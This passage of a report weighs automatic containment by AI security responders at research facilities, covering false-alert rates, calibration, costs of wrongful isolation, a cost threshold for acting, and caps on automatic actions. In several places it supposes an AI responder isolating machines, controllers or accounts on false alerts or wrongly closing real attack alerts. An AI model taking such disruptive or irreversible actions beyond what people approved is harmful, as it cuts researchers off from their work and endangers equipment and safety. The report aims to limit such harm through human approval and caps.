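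Espionage is usually much slower. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median dwell time (how long an intruder is present before being detected) was 14 days overall, but 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had infiltrated organisations. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that hides on network devices, stayed for nearly 400 days. Containing an intruder 45 minutes sooner after 122 days shortens the stay by less than 0.03%, and by then the intruder may have copied everything of interest.

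The 2018 intrusion at NCSA lasted about two weeks before a user's complaint exposed it. Isolating the machine one minute after the complaint instead of an hour later would have protected few additional passwords, but detecting the thief ten days earlier could have protected many.

For attacks like these, a site gains more from better detection and longer records than from faster containment. Kutscher recommends monitoring network devices and keeping logs for well over the standard 90 days. If an intruder has been present for 400 days and the logs go back only 90, the first 310 days are missing, including the break-in. Instant isolation can even backfire by alerting an intruder who has other ways in.

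It is often unclear from an alert what kind of attack is under way. CrowdStrike reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, as intruders used valid passwords and approved services. A stolen login used at night could be the start of a ransomware attack or part of an espionage campaign that has run for months. This uncertainty is a good reason to impose a brief, reversible restriction while someone investigates. Kaspersky suggests temporarily blocking a user or machine that produces an abnormal number of errors, or limiting the rate of its requests. A rate limit might slow a thief enough for the person on call to arrive, and it would keep a researcher with a badly written script connected.

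### What a fair measurement would need

Measuring the benefit properly requires comparing similar alerts that are handled differently. A site could choose a type of alert for which containment is easy to reverse, then randomly assign half of the new alerts to software that acts at once and notifies the analyst, and the rest to software that pages the analyst and waits. The site would record when the intruder first got in, when the alert appeared, when someone opened it and when containment took effect, and would report results for nights and weekends separately.

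Comparisons of automatic containment should measure how many further machines and accounts the intruder reached, how much data was stolen and how much working time was lost to wrongful containment. Mean response time should not be the main outcome, because software can always lower it by acting on every alert immediately. The software's results should include alerts on which it failed to act, because leaving them out would make it look more effective than it was.

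Few sites have enough real attacks to measure how much automatic containment reduces their spread. Suppose that 40% of intrusions spread when the software waits for a person and 20% spread when it acts at once. A study would need about 80 intrusions handled each way to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A university with ten suitable intrusions a year would need 16 years to reach that total, so several institutions would have to pool their results.

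Replaying old incidents is quicker. The site gives the software the logs in their original order, notes when the software would have acted, and checks what the intruder had reached by then. The logs need accurate times and must include days without an attack, so that the test also counts mistaken actions. A replay cannot show how the intruder would have reacted. An intruder like the one at Hugging Face, which switched routes whenever a channel closed, might have continued by another route.

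## How often an automatic alarm is wrong

Software that contains an intruder within a minute of an alert will act just as quickly on a false alert. At many sites most alerts are false, even if the detector flags only a tiny share of harmless events, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

### From false-positive rate to precision

Three quantities determine how far anyone can trust an alert: the base rate (b), the detection rate (d), which is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (f), which is the share of harmless events that it flags. Of all events, a share b × d are attacks that trigger an alert, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless events that trigger one. Precision, the share of alerts that concern a real attack, is therefore:

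precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a laboratory records a million events a day, 10 of which are attacks. Its detector flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 9/1,009, or about 0.9%. An AI responder that disabled an account after every alert would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

Catching all ten attacks instead of nine would raise precision only to 10/1,010, or about 1%. To reach 90% precision, the detector could raise only one false alert a day alongside its nine true ones, which would require a false-positive rate of about one in a million, a thousand times lower than before.

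The original detector is also 99.9% accurate, since it misclassifies only 1,001 of the million events. But a program that never raised an alert would miss every attack and still be 99.999% accurate, so accuracy doesn't help a buyer judge a detector.

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its error rates while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to security alarms. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector flags all 20 of those records and one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% are real. He concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do, and he doubted that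 any detector could achieve a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 while still catching half of all intrusions. He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the same calculation works with other frequencies.

A false-positive rate also means little unless the vendor defines what counts as an event. At one false alert per million connections, Berkeley Lab's roughly 185 million daily connections would still produce about 185 false alerts a day.

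An alarm can reach such low rates by requiring a second sign, as the analyst did with the 2:40 login and the new Duo device. If each sign appears in 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events, and the two are independent, both appear in 81% of attacks but in only one in a million harmless events, which raises precision to about 89%. Real signs are rarely independent, though. A researcher who replaces a lost phone at a conference abroad produces a foreign login and a new device on the same night.

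The formula also helps explain why research networks could automate the blocking of scanners so early. The base rate at NCSA's decoy addresses was close to 1, which makes even a crude rule precise.

### The work behind a thousand alerts

If each alert takes five minutes to examine, the laboratory's 1,009 alerts a day take 84 hours. A two-person SOC working eight-hour shifts has 16 hours, enough for 192 alerts. If it picks them at random, it will see fewer than two of the nine attacks on average. To examine every alert, it would have to spend less than a minute on each.

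Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and accuracy in analysts who receive more alerts than they can examine. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) links it to staff leaving and missed incidents. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a well-known example, the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A newly installed detector flagged the malware, and Target's security operations centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. According to the paper, this is not unusual, because false alarms make teams unwilling to let software make decisions that could disrupt the business.

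It is harder to establish whether false alarms impair judgement by themselves. Axelsson believed that they would soon teach a security officer to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to check. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested a related idea on 51 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They judged 50 alarms about users who had apparently logged in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. For one group, half the alarms were false. For the other, 43 of the 50 were, or 86%. (The paper calls this share the "false alarm rate", which is one minus the detector's precision and not its false-positive rate.)

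Both groups escalated about 85% of the real attacks. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and only 33% of its escalations were correct, compared with 80% in the other group (all these figures are medians). Much of that drop occurred because real attacks made up a smaller share of its alarms. The results of the group with fewer false alarms imply that it escalated roughly a fifth of them. People with the same habits who saw 7 attacks and 43 false alarms would escalate about 6 attacks and 9 false alarms, so only 40% of their escalations would be correct. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly.

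The false alarms slowed people down, but there is little sign that they made people's judgement worse. The session lasted only an hour, though, so it can't show how people would perform after a year of night shifts. The paper also mentions an earlier phishing experiment in which detection got worse only when 99% of the alarms were false, a level the laboratory in the example has reached.

### What real alerts turn out to be

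The 99% in the title of *99% False Positives* is one lead analyst's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, five of which monitored other organisations' networks. None belonged to a university. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives. One respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another in 50 of every 200.

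The interviews showed that analysts use "false positive" for two different things. Sometimes the detector is wrong. More often the alert is a benign trigger, meaning the activity matches the rule exactly but is legitimate. For example, one customer of a monitoring company sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. The distinction helps in judging the quality of a rule, but if an AI responder blocks a legitimate purchase, the buyer is affected the same way in either case.

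Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, provide measurements from NCSA, the supercomputing centre with the black hole router. They analysed 115.6 million alerts that Zeek raised between 2018 and 2022, and worked with the centre's analysts to classify the 14.4 million from December 2020 onwards:

| What the alert concerned | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
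| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Even the 0.01% figure makes the detector look more accurate than it was, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts came from a single compromised database server. The remaining 13 came from two other attacks. In about 19 months, the centre therefore had 14.4 million alerts and three known successful attacks.

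The precision of these alerts depends on which action they would trigger. Even a failed attack justifies blocking the outside address it came from, and by that standard at least 27% of the alerts were right. Isolating the targeted server is justified only if the attack succeeded, and only about one alert in 13,000 was known to meet that stricter standard. A site should therefore calculate precision separately for each action it wants to automate.

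Even NCSA's deliberately cautious automatic blocking often hit legitimate activity. The router handled 44.9% of the alerts by itself. Yang and colleagues classified about 39% of these blocked alerts (17.5% of all alerts) as benign triggers, such as scans by outside security companies. These figures count alerts, not addresses, so a few noisy test machines may account for most of the benign ones. Blocking a hired tester does little harm, but it shows that a high-confidence rule can still match legitimate activity.

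After the automatic blocks, about 13,800 alerts a day remained for a SOC with nine members. Spending five minutes on each would have taken more than 1,100 hours a day, which was impossible for a team that size. The alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, which users or other teams discovered. These figures come from network alerts at one open research centre, so they apply well to laboratories but poorly to banks.

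Other sites report very different volumes, partly because some count raw alerts and others count only those that reach an analyst. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation, which one person could examine in a long shift. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single tool on a company network, all triggered by six rules. The example's 1,009 alerts a day is high for a typical organisation but low compared with NCSA's volume.

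### Why benchmark results transfer badly

A university that wants to buy a detector or triage program will usually see its results on public test data, which contain a far higher share of attacks than real networks do. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested language models on 1,247 alerts, of which 225, or 18%, concerned attacks. If a program escalated 95% of attack alerts and 1% of harmless ones, 95% of its escalations would be correct on this mixture. The figure would be 46% on the example laboratory's alerts and less than 1% on NCSA's, where only successful attacks are counted.

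Test data can also make attacks too easy to recognise. In the same sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about rejected web requests, and no harmless alert came from either rule. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would catch 98% of the attack alerts with no false escalations. On a real campus, harmless but badly written scripts would also trigger these rules.

The labels are often too simple as well. Yang and colleagues point out that public datasets usually divide traffic into "attack" and "benign", with no separate category for failed attempts or benign triggers. If the developer labels failed attempts as attacks, the model learns to raise alerts that nobody needs to investigate, but labelling them as benign teaches it to treat hostile behaviour as normal.

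Research networks have plenty of activity that a test network lacks. At NCSA, 1.4 million alerts concerned websites hosted on the centre's own machines under outside names. Such sites are common in joint projects but can also indicate a compromised machine. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the centre's security staff had set up and not documented. A model trained elsewhere could not have learned to recognise either.

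A method for ranking alerts can work well on one network and be close to useless on another. Uetz and colleagues ranked alerts in eight datasets and measured how often a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking by the severity level that each rule's author had assigned scored 0.72 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

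Test material may also have leaked into training. Axelsson made a related complaint in 1999 about an evaluation in which developers had practised on data very similar to the test data. This is harder to rule out with language models. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used 25 incident scenarios from training websites, all with public solutions. To guard against leakage, they reworded the scenarios, renamed the files, and ran a further test on exercises published after the models' training had ended. These precautions are sensible, but they do not make the exercises more like incidents on a particular campus network.

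Researchers use such material because organisations rarely share real incident data. Eilertsen and colleagues tested their system on two half-hour periods of data from one web server in a test network, one with an attack and one without. They invented the alert that started each investigation. Repeating the test many times shows how consistent the model is, but not how well it would perform on a different network.

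### Calibrating a confidence score

Many detectors attach a confidence score to each alert. Letting the AI responder act whenever the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.9 makes sense only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the alerts with a score of 0.9 concern real attacks.

A score that is well calibrated on the developer's data can be badly wrong on a campus. Suppose that half the alerts in the developer's data were attacks. A correct score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1, so this score is nine times as common among attacks as among harmless alerts. At the laboratory, the odds that an alert is a real attack are 9 to 1,000 before considering the score. Multiplying by nine gives 81 to 1,000, or a chance of about 7.5%. Even this figure assumes that harmless alerts at the laboratory resemble those in the developer's data.

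To calibrate the score locally, the site runs the detector for some weeks without letting it act. Analysts then investigate a random sample of alerts from each score range, and the site replaces each original score with the share of sampled alerts in its range that were real attacks. It should repeat this when the network changes, for example when a new instrument arrives, or when the developer updates the model.

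The highest scores matter most for automatic action and are the hardest to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the alerts above a threshold are false, a site needs to check about 300 randomly chosen alerts and find no false ones. NCSA had three known successful attacks in 19 months, so a site like it could not calibrate a score for successful intrusions from its own records, though it could for common events such as password guessing.

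Analysts also misjudge alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a working SOC judged real alarms from their own network. Their verdicts were correct in 83% of cases, but they could rarely justify them correctly. If one verdict in six is wrong, a detector that is always right will appear to be right only 83% of the time. The calibration sample therefore needs a second reviewer or confirmation from the account's owner.

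*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that missed attacks and false alarms do different amounts of harm, so a calibrated score alone isn't enough to set the threshold.

### Whether automation cures alert fatigue

There is a good case that closing alerts automatically helps. *CORTEX* (2025) cites AACT, which imitates analysts' decisions and closes harmless alerts by itself, as one of several systems that reduced workload while missing few attacks. Suppose a similar program closes 95% of the example laboratory's false alerts and, by mistake, 10% of its true ones. Analysts would get about 58 alerts a day instead of 1,009, and checking those 58 would take less than five hours of work. They would see eight of the nine attacks, while the two-person team that picked alerts at random would see fewer than two.

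However, the program would also close about 330 attack alerts a year, and Tsegai and colleagues warn that a closed alert may get no further review. An unread alert stays in the queue, where an analyst working on something else might find it. The 10% is also optimistic for many current designs. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of using a language model, and each missed at least 40% of attack alerts. Each wrongly closed alert shortens the queue while the intruder stays in the network, so a SOC that judges the program by queue length would count these mistakes as progress.

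Finding wrongly closed attacks takes a lot of analysts' time. If analysts re-examined 50 randomly chosen closed alerts each day, they would spend about four hours a day and find a wrongly closed attack roughly once every three weeks. A program that learns from analysts' past decisions may also copy their mistakes.

Ranking alerts is safer because it closes none of them. The best combination of rules that Uetz and colleagues tested scored 0.92 on average. At that score, about 80 of 1,000 false alerts would rank above an average true alert. Two analysts working down the list could examine 192 alerts in a day and would probably reach most of the attacks, while the rest would stay in the queue.

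Sites can also reduce alerts at the source. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats the criticism that machine-learning filters are "end of pipe" solutions, which process the excess alerts from unspecific rules but don't correct the rules. At NCSA, about 2.6 million alerts, or 18% of the total, were reports of logging failures. Sending those to a separate maintenance list would have removed them from the queue without any risk of closing an alert about a real attack.

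Filtering is also not enough to make automatic containment safe. Of the 58 alerts left after the program filters them, 50 are still false. If an AI responder acted on all 58, it would carry out about 50 wrongful containments a day, and the resulting help desk calls would offset much of the work it saved the analysts.

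## What a wrongful containment costs and when acting at once is worth it

A site could tolerate fifty wrongful containments a day if each delayed an email by a minute, but even one could be disastrous if it disrupted a critical cooling plant. The site therefore has to work out what each action would interrupt before it can decide how strong the evidence must be for an AI responder to take that action.

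### What stops when a machine is cut off

Some research survives an interruption well. Large supercomputer jobs usually save their progress at intervals, so they lose only the work since the last save, but that can still be a lot. If an AI responder isolates a file server that a 500-node job depends on six hours after the job's last save, the centre loses 3,000 node-hours of computing. Other jobs that use the same server may fail too.

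Transfer software can often resume where it stopped, so isolating a transfer node for an hour may delay the transfer by little more than an hour. Isolation does more harm if an instrument keeps producing data in the meantime. A detector that writes 1 gigabyte per second to a 20-terabyte buffer will fill it in about five and a half hours, and must then stop recording or discard data.

Isolating the computer that monitors a freezer can put biological samples at risk. The freezer keeps running, but nobody gets a message if it warms up on Saturday night. Isolating networked patient monitors in clinics or gas detectors in laboratories could block alarms in the same way and harm people.

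Wrongful containment also weakens the security team's authority. A researcher who has lost a night's data to a false alarm may connect the next instrument through a private router, leaving the team able to monitor less of the network.

### What an hour of lost time costs

Some facilities publish hourly or daily rates, which give a rough idea of what an interruption costs. Brookhaven National Laboratory charges $790 an hour in fiscal year 2026 for proprietary research at NSLS-II, its X-ray source. Idaho State University's *Accelerator Pricing* lists its 40 MeV electron accelerator at $12,600 per 10-hour day ($1,260 an hour) for federal users and $15,750 ($1,575 an hour) for private ones.

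Downtime costs much more at large telescopes. ALMA, an array of radio antennas in Chile, costs $90 million a year to operate whether or not it observes. Physics Today's *ALMA still recovering from devastating cyberattack* puts the cost of its 2022 outage at just under $250,000 a day, or about $10,300 an hour. In 2009, Yale Daily News' *Yale astronomers stargaze in Hawaii* put the Keck telescopes in Hawaii at $100,000 a night, including construction.

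These are average costs. A facility that loses an hour doesn't spend an extra $10,300, but it gets no science for the staff and power it has already paid for. Researchers usually don't pay for the lost hour either. According to SLAC's *DOE Non-Proprietary User Agreement Required to Access National User Facilities* (2022), these US Department of Energy facilities are free for open research and charge the full cost only for proprietary work. A university group that loses a shift loses its data and its place in the schedule.

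The average can therefore be too high or too low. The real loss may be small if the facility can offer another slot next week, but if the group was observing a supernova that has since faded, it cannot repeat the observation. A short interruption can also ruin a long measurement. At Brookhaven's rate, 20 minutes of beam time is worth about $260, but if losing that time spoils a 12-hour scan, the loss is nearly $9,500.

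Faults already interrupt work at research facilities. Argonne National Laboratory's *Summary of FY2025 Operational Statistics*, which covers its X-ray source, lists 119 faults in 3,456 scheduled hours over two runs, with an average recovery time of 1.29 hours. A false alarm that stopped the beam for an hour would be no worse than an ordinary fault. But the X-ray source averaged only 0.87 faults per day of delivered beam, so one false alarm a day would more than double the interruptions.

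### Why isolating a controller can be worse than isolating a laptop

A controller is a small computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or magnets. If it loses its connection, it may keep running on the last settings it received, whereas a laptop's owner would notice and stop working. The controller's operators may be looking at a frozen screen (loss of view) or sending commands that never arrive (loss of control). If a cooling pump then starts to fail, nobody in the control room can see the temperature rise or switch to the spare. Engineers can program a controller to shut its equipment down when it loses contact, which is often safer but ends the experiment.

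The harm done by disconnecting a network depends largely on whether operators can still reach their equipment. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory discovered an intrusion in April 2011, staff disconnected the control network of the Spallation Neutron Source, an accelerator at the laboratory, from the laboratory's network at the single firewall joining the two. According to Hartman, in *Protecting Accelerator Control Systems in the Face of Sophisticated Cyber Attacks*, the accelerator went on operating normally, with a 1-megawatt beam and all its safety systems working. The control room was on the same side of the firewall as the equipment, so the operators could still monitor and control it. Outside experts, however, could no longer monitor or repair the machine remotely. Hartman calls this mostly an inconvenience over several weeks, but adds that operating for longer would require some remote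 access.

In August 2023, after an intrusion stopped observations at Gemini North in Hawaii, NOIRLab, which runs several US-funded observatories, also disconnected the network serving its mid-sized telescopes in Chile as a precaution. NOIRLab (2023) reported that remote observing was then unavailable at two of them, so staff on the mountain made the observations. The disconnection also affected telescopes at the same sites that other institutions operated remotely, and NOIRLab's staff had to help put them into a safe state. An AI responder that disconnected an unstaffed site in the same way could leave a dome open with nobody able to close it.

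Leaving a compromised controller connected can also be dangerous. Hartman describes Stuxnet, malware that changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the operators' screens showed normal values. It destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges. The attack had already prevented the operators from seeing the real speeds, and isolating the controllers early might have saved equipment.

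A site can prepare for both dangers by deciding in advance where to cut network connections. The firewall at the accelerator was a good choice because staff had already used it several times for complete isolation and knew what would keep working. An AI responder that picks a controller from a list of network addresses does so without that experience. *SENTINEL-RL* classes disconnecting any machine as an irreversible action that needs a person's approval. This rule is stricter than necessary for most laptops but is a reasonable default for controllers.

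### Outages on record

The best-documented automatic mistake happened over the Easter weekend of 2025, when Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, locked legitimate users out of their accounts. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), written by an administrator who was locked out, reproduces an explanation that Microsoft's support staff sent to customers. Microsoft had discovered that it was storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep a person logged in, instead of only information about the tokens. When it cancelled those tokens as a precaution, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

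The administrator found that a component called MACE Credential Revocation had acted on the account at 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April, about a minute after it first appeared in the organisation's system. Microsoft's statement dates the alerts to Sunday, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. Microsoft's service status page showed no problem. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that various organisations had lockouts and that users received differing explanations. Some of the locked accounts didn't use passwords, which Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) cites as a sign that the alerts were false.

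Resetting the password unblocked the administrator's account. That is easy for someone at a desk who has set up self-service recovery, but a poor remedy for an astronomer in the middle of a night's observing. Microsoft's statement doesn't include the number of locked accounts, so neither an error rate nor a total cost can be calculated from the incident. The lockouts came from a mistake during a clean-up, and there is no sign that a model had misjudged anyone's behaviour, so careful local calibration of a confidence score would not have prevented them. Still, the incident is good evidence that a single error at a provider can lock out users at many organisations within hours.

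In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed millions of Windows computers around the world and led to lawsuits. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, because a computer that crashes while starting can't download the correction. An AI responder can create the same difficulty if it isolates a machine so completely that the command to reconnect it can't get through. The outage is no evidence about how often containment decisions are wrong, because no detector had judged those computers to be compromised.

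At Oak Ridge in 2011, people decided to disconnect the laboratory from the internet. Hartman reports that about 500 employees received an email that looked like a benefits announcement, and about 10% clicked on its link. One of them had enough privileges for the malware to spread. The laboratory detected the intrusion four days later but chose to watch the intruder before disconnecting. It disconnected on 15 April, around midnight according to its director, who is quoted in *Oak Ridge hit by cyber attack* (Hale, 2011). Route Fifty's *Oak Ridge still without Internet access due to malware attack* (2011) reports that email returned on 19 April, but the laboratory stayed off the internet until 1 May.

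The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* reports that the intruder was real and took about one gigabyte of data, so this was not a wrongful containment. But a disconnection interrupts the same work whether or not there is an intruder, so the 16 days offline still help show how much a wrongful one could disrupt. A false alarm would probably be shorter, since staff spent part of that time cleaning and rebuilding machines. Hartman also describes a less obvious risk. With the accelerator's network separated, staff had more reason to carry data in and out on removable drives, which can bring in malware, so isolating a network for too long can give attackers a new way in.

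The University of Michigan also disconnected deliberately, on the afternoon of Sunday 27 August 2023, just before classes began. Its chief information officer called this an "intentional decision to sever our ties to the internet" (Dissent, 2023, *University of Michigan severs ties to internet after cyberattack*). The disruption lasted nearly four days and affected more than 100,000 students and staff (Bridge Michigan, *University of Michigan restores internet access, still mum on security issue*). If each of them lost an hour, the university lost more than 100,000 hours. Some work could continue because cloud services such as Google, Zoom and the Canvas teaching platform still worked over mobile networks and off-campus connections (Michigan Radio, 2023).

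Waiting did harm at Michigan too. University of Michigan's *August 2023 Data Incident* (2023) says that the university detected suspicious activity on 23 August and that the intruder had access until the 27th. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Reissues Data Breach Alert Following University of Michigan Network Infiltration* (2023), the intruder reached personal data belonging to students, employees, patients and research participants, among others. Software that cut the connection on the 23rd might have protected much of this data. However, software that acts on the first suspicious signs would presumably also have disconnected 100,000 people on other days, when similar signs were false alarms.

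### How sure the software has to be

The Michigan example contains the two quantities that matter. Let C be the cost of a wrongful action until someone undoes it, and G the loss that the site avoids by acting at once instead of waiting for a person to review the alert. If p is the probability that the alert concerns a real attack, the possible losses are:

| | Real attack (probability p) | Harmless event (probability 1 − p) |
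|---|---|---|
| Act at once | No extra loss | C |
| Wait for review | G | No extra loss |

A real attack requires containment either way, so the disruption it causes doesn't count against acting early. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C from acting at once and p × G from waiting. Acting is better when (1 − p) × C is less than p × G, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + G)

For a group of similar alerts, p is their precision. G depends on how long the review would take. If there is a 10% chance that an intruder will do $200,000 of damage before an analyst is ready to act, G is $20,000.

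With G at $20,000, the rule gives these thresholds. The costs for the laptop and the transfer server are invented, while the others are based on the facilities' own figures.

| What the action interrupts | C | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's laptop | $200 | 1% |
| A data-transfer server, restored quickly | $5,000 | 20% |
| An eight-hour shift at Brookhaven's hourly rate | $6,320 | 24% |
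| A day on Idaho State's accelerator at the federal rate | $12,600 | 39% |
| A data-transfer server, restored slowly | $50,000 | 71% |
| A day of observing at ALMA | $250,000 | 93% |

The two rows for the transfer server involve the same detector. If an outage costs $5,000 an hour, restoring the server in one hour instead of ten cuts C from $50,000 to $5,000, and the necessary probability falls from 71% to 20%. Arranging for someone to restore the server within an hour may require only a phone number, a tested procedure and permission to use it, while improving the detector enough to have the same effect could take years.

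The example laboratory's detector has a precision of 0.9%, just below the threshold for containing a laptop at once. After the filtering program closed most of the false alerts, precision was about 14%, which is ample for a laptop but too low for even the quickly restored server. Requiring two independent signs raised precision to about 89%, which is enough for both the quickly restored server and the slowly restored one.

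G changes through the day. During office hours, with an analyst ten minutes away, the chance of serious damage before review might be only 1%, reducing G to $2,000. The threshold for isolating the laptop would then rise from 1% to 9%. A site could reasonably let the software isolate laptops without approval at night but require approval during the day.

Expensive equipment raises G as well as C. ALMA spent at least a month recovering from its attack, which at $250,000 a day comes to $7.5 million. If waiting for review raised the chance of such an outage by five percentage points, G would be $375,000, and stopping the telescope for a day would require a 40% probability that the attack is real, instead of 93%. Even then, quick isolation may not prevent a shutdown. According to NRAO's *ALMA’s Recovery from October 29 Cyberattack* (2022), staff quickly isolated the antennas, the data archive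 and the computer that combines the antennas' signals, but the attack had affected other systems and ALMA had to stop observing.

The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If a reviewer would wrongly approve isolation for one harmless alert in five, waiting would prevent only 80% of wrongful isolations, and the threshold for the slowly restored server would fall from 71% to 67%. The threshold would fall further if reviewers also missed real attacks.

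A site can also take actions that fall between isolating a machine and doing nothing. For each one, it can calculate the expected benefit over waiting, p × G − (1 − p) × C. At a probability of 30%, isolating the slowly restored server gives an expected loss of $29,000. Suppose that blocking only the one outside address the server is sending data to would cost $1,000 if wrong and avoid $15,000 of the loss if right. The expected gain would be $3,800, which is better than either isolating the server or waiting.

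*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) scores each action by multiplying its containment value by one weight and subtracting its business impact multiplied by another. In the paper's demonstration, an alert suggests that someone is misusing a finance employee's account. The weights are 0.7 for containment and 0.3 for impact. Isolating the workstation, with a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15, scores highest at 0.599. Disabling the account scores 0.498, and monitoring alone scores 0.105.

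The formula leaves out the probability that the attack is real. The system estimates how likely each explanation is, but before scoring any action it uses a model of the network to discard explanations that don't fit, and in this case it discarded the innocent one. With these weights, if impact runs from 0 to 1, as the examples suggest, isolating the workstation would score 0.344 even at the maximum impact. That is still far above monitoring, so the score alone would favour isolation even if the workstation controlled an accelerator. A separate check sends high-impact plans to an analyst, so safety depends on that check and on realistic impact values. Roy and Singh used simplified estimates of impact and a 50-machine model network, and executed no real actions.

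### Where the rule fails

The threshold is easy to calculate, but the probability that an alert is real is often unknown, especially for successful intrusions, which are rare at any one site. A range is still enough for some decisions. Suppose analysts can say only that between 5% and 50% of a certain type of alert are real. The site can then let the software isolate laptops, for which the threshold is 1%, but not the slowly restored server, for which it is 71%. The threshold for the quickly restored server is 20%, which falls within the range, so the site should require approval to isolate that server until it has better evidence.

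Faster restoration lowers only the part of C that grows with time, so it doesn't reduce irreversible harm. If isolating a server immediately ruins a $30,000 experiment and then costs $2,000 an hour, shortening the outage from ten hours to one lowers C from $50,000 to $32,000 and the threshold only from 71% to 62%. The rollback scripts that *SENTINEL-RL* requires for every action have the same limit, because they can restore the server's connection but can't recover a measurement ruined by the isolation.

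Waiting can do irreversible harm, as automatic action can. Nobody can retrieve the patient data stolen at Michigan, for example, so forbidding every automatic action that could do irreversible harm is not necessarily the safest policy. Where only money or data is at risk, a site can make rough estimates of the harm from acting and from waiting, and compare them. Where a wrong action could injure someone, putting a price on the injury in the formula would give false precision. It is better to exclude controllers whose isolation could cause injury from automatic isolation and to contain the attack elsewhere, for example at a firewall that leaves the control room connected to its equipment.

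The rule also treats every alert separately, although one error can affect hundreds of machines. Suppose an isolated laptop costs $50 an hour and the help desk normally restores it in four hours, so C is $200. An alert with a 2% chance of being real is above the 1% threshold, so the software isolates the laptop. If a faulty detection rule flags 500 laptops at once and the help desk can restore 20 an hour, the last owner waits 25 hours and the average owner about 12.5. This raises C to $625 per laptop and the threshold to 3%, so a 2% chance no longer justifies isolating them. Isolating all 500 by mistake costs about $312,000, three times the total at $200 per laptop.

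Five hundred simultaneous alerts could come from a bad detection rule or from malware that spreads by itself, which would make immediate action more valuable than usual. A person can often tell which by examining two or three of the laptops, so the software should stop after a limited number of actions and page someone.

### Choosing a cap

The cap depends on how much the site is willing to lose to one mistake. A site that could accept a $10,000 loss might allow 50 laptops at $200 each, but only two transfer servers at $5,000 each. Separate caps for each type of action are therefore better than a single cap. Berkeley Lab's experience suggests that low caps on internal machines would seldom get in the way, since the lab cuts off no more than about ten of its own machines a day. Blocks on outside scanners need a far higher cap.

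An hourly cap is not enough at a site with no weekend staff. Ten isolations an hour would allow 640 between Friday evening and Monday morning. The site should also limit how many isolations can be in force at once, and the software should not be able to lift that limit itself. If the limit is 20, the software stops at 20 and keeps paging until a person has looked.

Any cap on automatic isolation will sometimes let an attack spread. If malware infects 100 machines an hour and the software may isolate only 20, the rest stay connected until someone responds to the page. The person on call therefore needs a quick way to raise the cap. A site with no one on call has to choose between risking larger mistakes with a higher cap and more damage from fast attacks with a lower one. *SENTINEL-RL* mentions rate limits among its safeguards but gives no numbers, so it offers little guidance on how to set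 them.

Counting machines also misses cases where isolating just one causes an outage. Isolating a site's only DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, could disrupt nearly everyone. *SENTINEL-RL* first tries each containment action on a simulated copy of the network to catch this kind of mistake. The simulation is only as accurate as the site's records, though, and research networks often contain unrecorded instruments. A simple additional rule is to bar the software from isolating the last working machine of any essential service.

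None of these caps would have prevented the Entra lockouts, because the mistake occurred in Microsoft's service, which the affected organisations did not control. A university that depends on an outside login provider should keep at least one emergency administrator account that the provider's automatic risk checks cannot block, and test it before a holiday weekend.

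## Testing an AI responder before giving it authority

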